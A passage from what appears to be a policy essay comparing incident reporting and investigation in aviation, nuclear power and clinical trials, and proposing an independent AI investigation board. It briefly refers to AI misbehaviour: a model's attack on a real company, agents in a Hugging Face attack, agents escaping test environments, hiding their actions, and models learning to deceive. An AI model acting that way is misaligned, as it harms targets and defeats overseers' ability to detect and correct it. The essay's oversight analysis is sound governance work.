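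The case also weakens the prediction that regulators raise too many alarms because the public blames them for disasters. The NRC would have faced heavy blame for an accident, but it still gave a lot of weight to the company's costs. In the cost model, a regulator that sympathises with the company acts as if it bore more of the cost of escalating, which raises its threshold for doing so.

### An investigator that needs no invitation

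The NTSB told a Senate committee that it determines the probable cause of accidents and recommends improvements, but doesn't set operating standards or certify aircraft. It can therefore criticise the FAA's decisions without having made them. Unlike METR at OpenAI, it can also open its own investigations and demand evidence.

Aircraft operators must notify the NTSB immediately of accidents and of a list of other events, such as a flight control failure, even if nobody is hurt. An operator has to decide whether an event is on the list, but not how serious it was.

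The NTSB also investigates near misses. In July 2017 an Air Canada jet almost landed on a taxiway in San Francisco where four airliners were waiting. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB investigated because a collision could have killed hundreds of people. Investigators had no cockpit voice recording because later flights had recorded over it before senior Air Canada officials realised how serious the incident was. Even an investigator with strong legal powers can lose evidence if a company is slow to recognise how serious an incident is.

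The NTSB invites manufacturers and airlines to help it gather facts because they know the aircraft well. Its own staff analyse the cause, and the companies do not write the conclusions, though they can still influence an investigation through the facts they supply.

The NTSB published its criticism of Boeing's assumptions in September 2019, almost 11 months after the first crash. The FAA had to respond to the NTSB's recommendations but didn't have to adopt them.

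### Trial committees that advise the sponsor

Many large clinical trials have a data monitoring committee, usually of outside doctors and statisticians. During the trial, its members can see how patients on each treatment are doing, while the company paying for the trial normally can't. They often agree in advance on what results would lead them to recommend stopping. The company usually appoints and pays them, and it decides whether to stop the trial.

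In December 2006 the committee monitoring a trial of Pfizer's heart drug torcetrapib reported 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the comparison group. Pfizer stopped the trial within a day, although it had reportedly spent about $800 million on the drug. Deaths were easy to count and patients had been randomly assigned to the groups, so Pfizer had little room to argue for a milder interpretation.

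An advisory committee has more influence when it can take its concerns to someone else. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79% effective in a US trial. The trial's monitoring board told federal officials that the company might have used outdated data, and the officials made the concern public within a day. AstraZeneca then published an updated figure of 76%. At OpenAI, Transluce can take concerns to a committee of the company's board, which is a weaker version of this route.

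A developer could set up a similar committee before a training run, give it access to all the transcripts and agree on which behaviours should lead the committee to recommend a pause. The committee would still need a way to find those behaviours in millions of transcripts, whereas a trial committee receives organised data on every patient.

### How much carries over to AI

These fields differ most in how likely someone is to find a case that was wrongly dismissed.

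| Field | Who classifies first? | Who has the final say? | Who might find a wrongly dismissed case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft design | Manufacturer | FAA | FAA staff, if they look beyond what the manufacturer calls significant |
| Cars | Manufacturer | Car safety regulator, which can order a recall | Regulators who notice a pattern in complaints and crashes |
| Medical devices | Manufacturer | FDA | Inspectors who read the files on unreported events |
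| Nuclear power | NRC inspector | NRC | Other NRC inspectors with access to the plant |
| US air accidents and listed incidents | Operator, using a fixed list | NTSB on the cause; FAA on new rules | NTSB staff, if they hear about the event |
| Clinical trials | Monitoring committee | Sponsor | Regulators who review the full trial data |

The NRC can put a number on the risk from a broken pump because engineers agree on the main ways a reactor can fail and have decades of data on pumps and valves. Nobody has comparable records for AI. If a regulator used the same colours for Mythos 5's attack on a real company, somebody would have to estimate whether it raised the yearly chance of a catastrophe by one in a million or one in a thousand. Honest experts could easily disagree by that much, and a developer that contested the grade could argue almost indefinitely.

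When the NRC's numerical methods don't fit, its managers can use qualitative criteria, such as how much protection remained after the failure. An AI regulator could also start with qualitative criteria, asking whether an agent got out of its test environment, whether it hid its actions, and whether a safeguard or luck stopped it. These questions leave room for judgment, but an outsider with the logs could check most of the answers.

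Formal severity scales in other industries can also make a guess look like a measurement, as happened when Boeing rated MCAS in 2016. The rating depended on how quickly pilots would react, and the House committee quotes an international review that found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on reaction times. MCAS was also new to commercial aircraft, so Boeing had no long record of how it failed. Classifying an AI incident today is quite similar in this respect.

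These industries' procedures are easier to copy than their severity grades. A developer can record its reasons for dismissing an incident, as medical device manufacturers must, without knowing the probability of a catastrophe. A regulator can likewise explain its reasoning to a developer and set a deadline for a reply.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency that would look for the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend improvements. Companies would have to report some incidents, and anyone could report others voluntarily. CSET bases this partly on US healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare, and on transport, where boards' findings led to safety improvements.

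The agency would hear about more incidents if it received reports from several sources. If it also chose which ones to investigate, as the NTSB can, a developer couldn't prevent an investigation by calling an incident routine.

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then investigate the model and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards.

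Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help someone without cybersecurity training break into a company. If an untrained customer then uses the model to break into one, the developer must report it, even if the break-in does no harm. This definition suits catastrophic-relevant incidents well because it depends on what an event shows about the model.

But the developer writes the claims. A developer that claims only that its model is "unlikely to provide substantial assistance" could argue that a single break-in doesn't weaken that claim, so the agency would have to reject vague claims before a model's release. Ortega's proposal also covers only publicly released models, although he notes that developers could write similar cases for internal use. Without that extension, the proposal would have missed most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

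Ortega justifies borrowing from aviation, nuclear power and biological research by arguing that their worst accidents, like AI's, could kill thousands of people. That similarity is a good reason to want an equally serious system for AI, but it doesn't show that the same system would work. A nuclear regulator can recognise a damaged reactor much more easily than an AI agency can recognise a model that has learned to deceive.

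The two proposals also differ on whether investigators should have regulatory powers. An agency that can order changes doesn't depend on a regulator to act on its advice. But if it had accepted a developer's national security case before release, it would have a reason to defend that decision after an incident. The NTSB avoids this conflict because it doesn't certify aircraft. For AI, a board could investigate incidents while a separate agency enforced the rules. The law could require that agency to explain publicly why it rejected any of the board's recommendations.

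The closest US precedent in computing is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022. Its members included people from industry, and it couldn't compel companies to give evidence. It still published a harsh report on Microsoft's security in 2024, after hackers linked to China had read US officials' emails. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US phone companies.

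An AI board set up by executive action could end the same way. A board created by statute, with fixed terms for its members, would be harder to close, though in 2025 the administration also removed the NTSB's vice chair before his term ended.

### Expertise, secrecy and speed

An AI board might need only about 25 investigators, if it investigated 20 incidents a year and each occupied five people for three months. Hiring even that many qualified people would be difficult, because AI companies and METR want them too. Developers could supply additional experts to help gather evidence, as aircraft manufacturers do, but the board's own staff would have to know enough to notice if those experts steered them towards an explanation that suited the developer.

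Secrecy is a harder problem, because a board that held model weights and agents' logs from every developer would be an even more attractive target than METR, and its reports could help attackers. In aviation, US law keeps cockpit recordings private but lets the NTSB publish relevant parts of the transcripts. It also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

An AI board could similarly examine models on the developer's own computers and at first publish only its conclusions. But governments may also want to keep AI capabilities secret from rivals, and officials could use that as an excuse to hide an embarrassing finding. An independent official with access to the full report could review each redaction, although outsiders would still have to trust that official.

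A full NTSB investigation usually takes a year or more, and a developer may replace an AI model several times in that period. But the NTSB typically publishes preliminary facts within about a month and can make urgent recommendations before it finishes. An AI board could do the same, and its final report would still be useful if later models had similar training.

A developer could delete logs or retire a model before even a fast board arrives. The duty to preserve records should therefore start as soon as an event on a fixed list occurs, without waiting for anyone to decide how serious it is.
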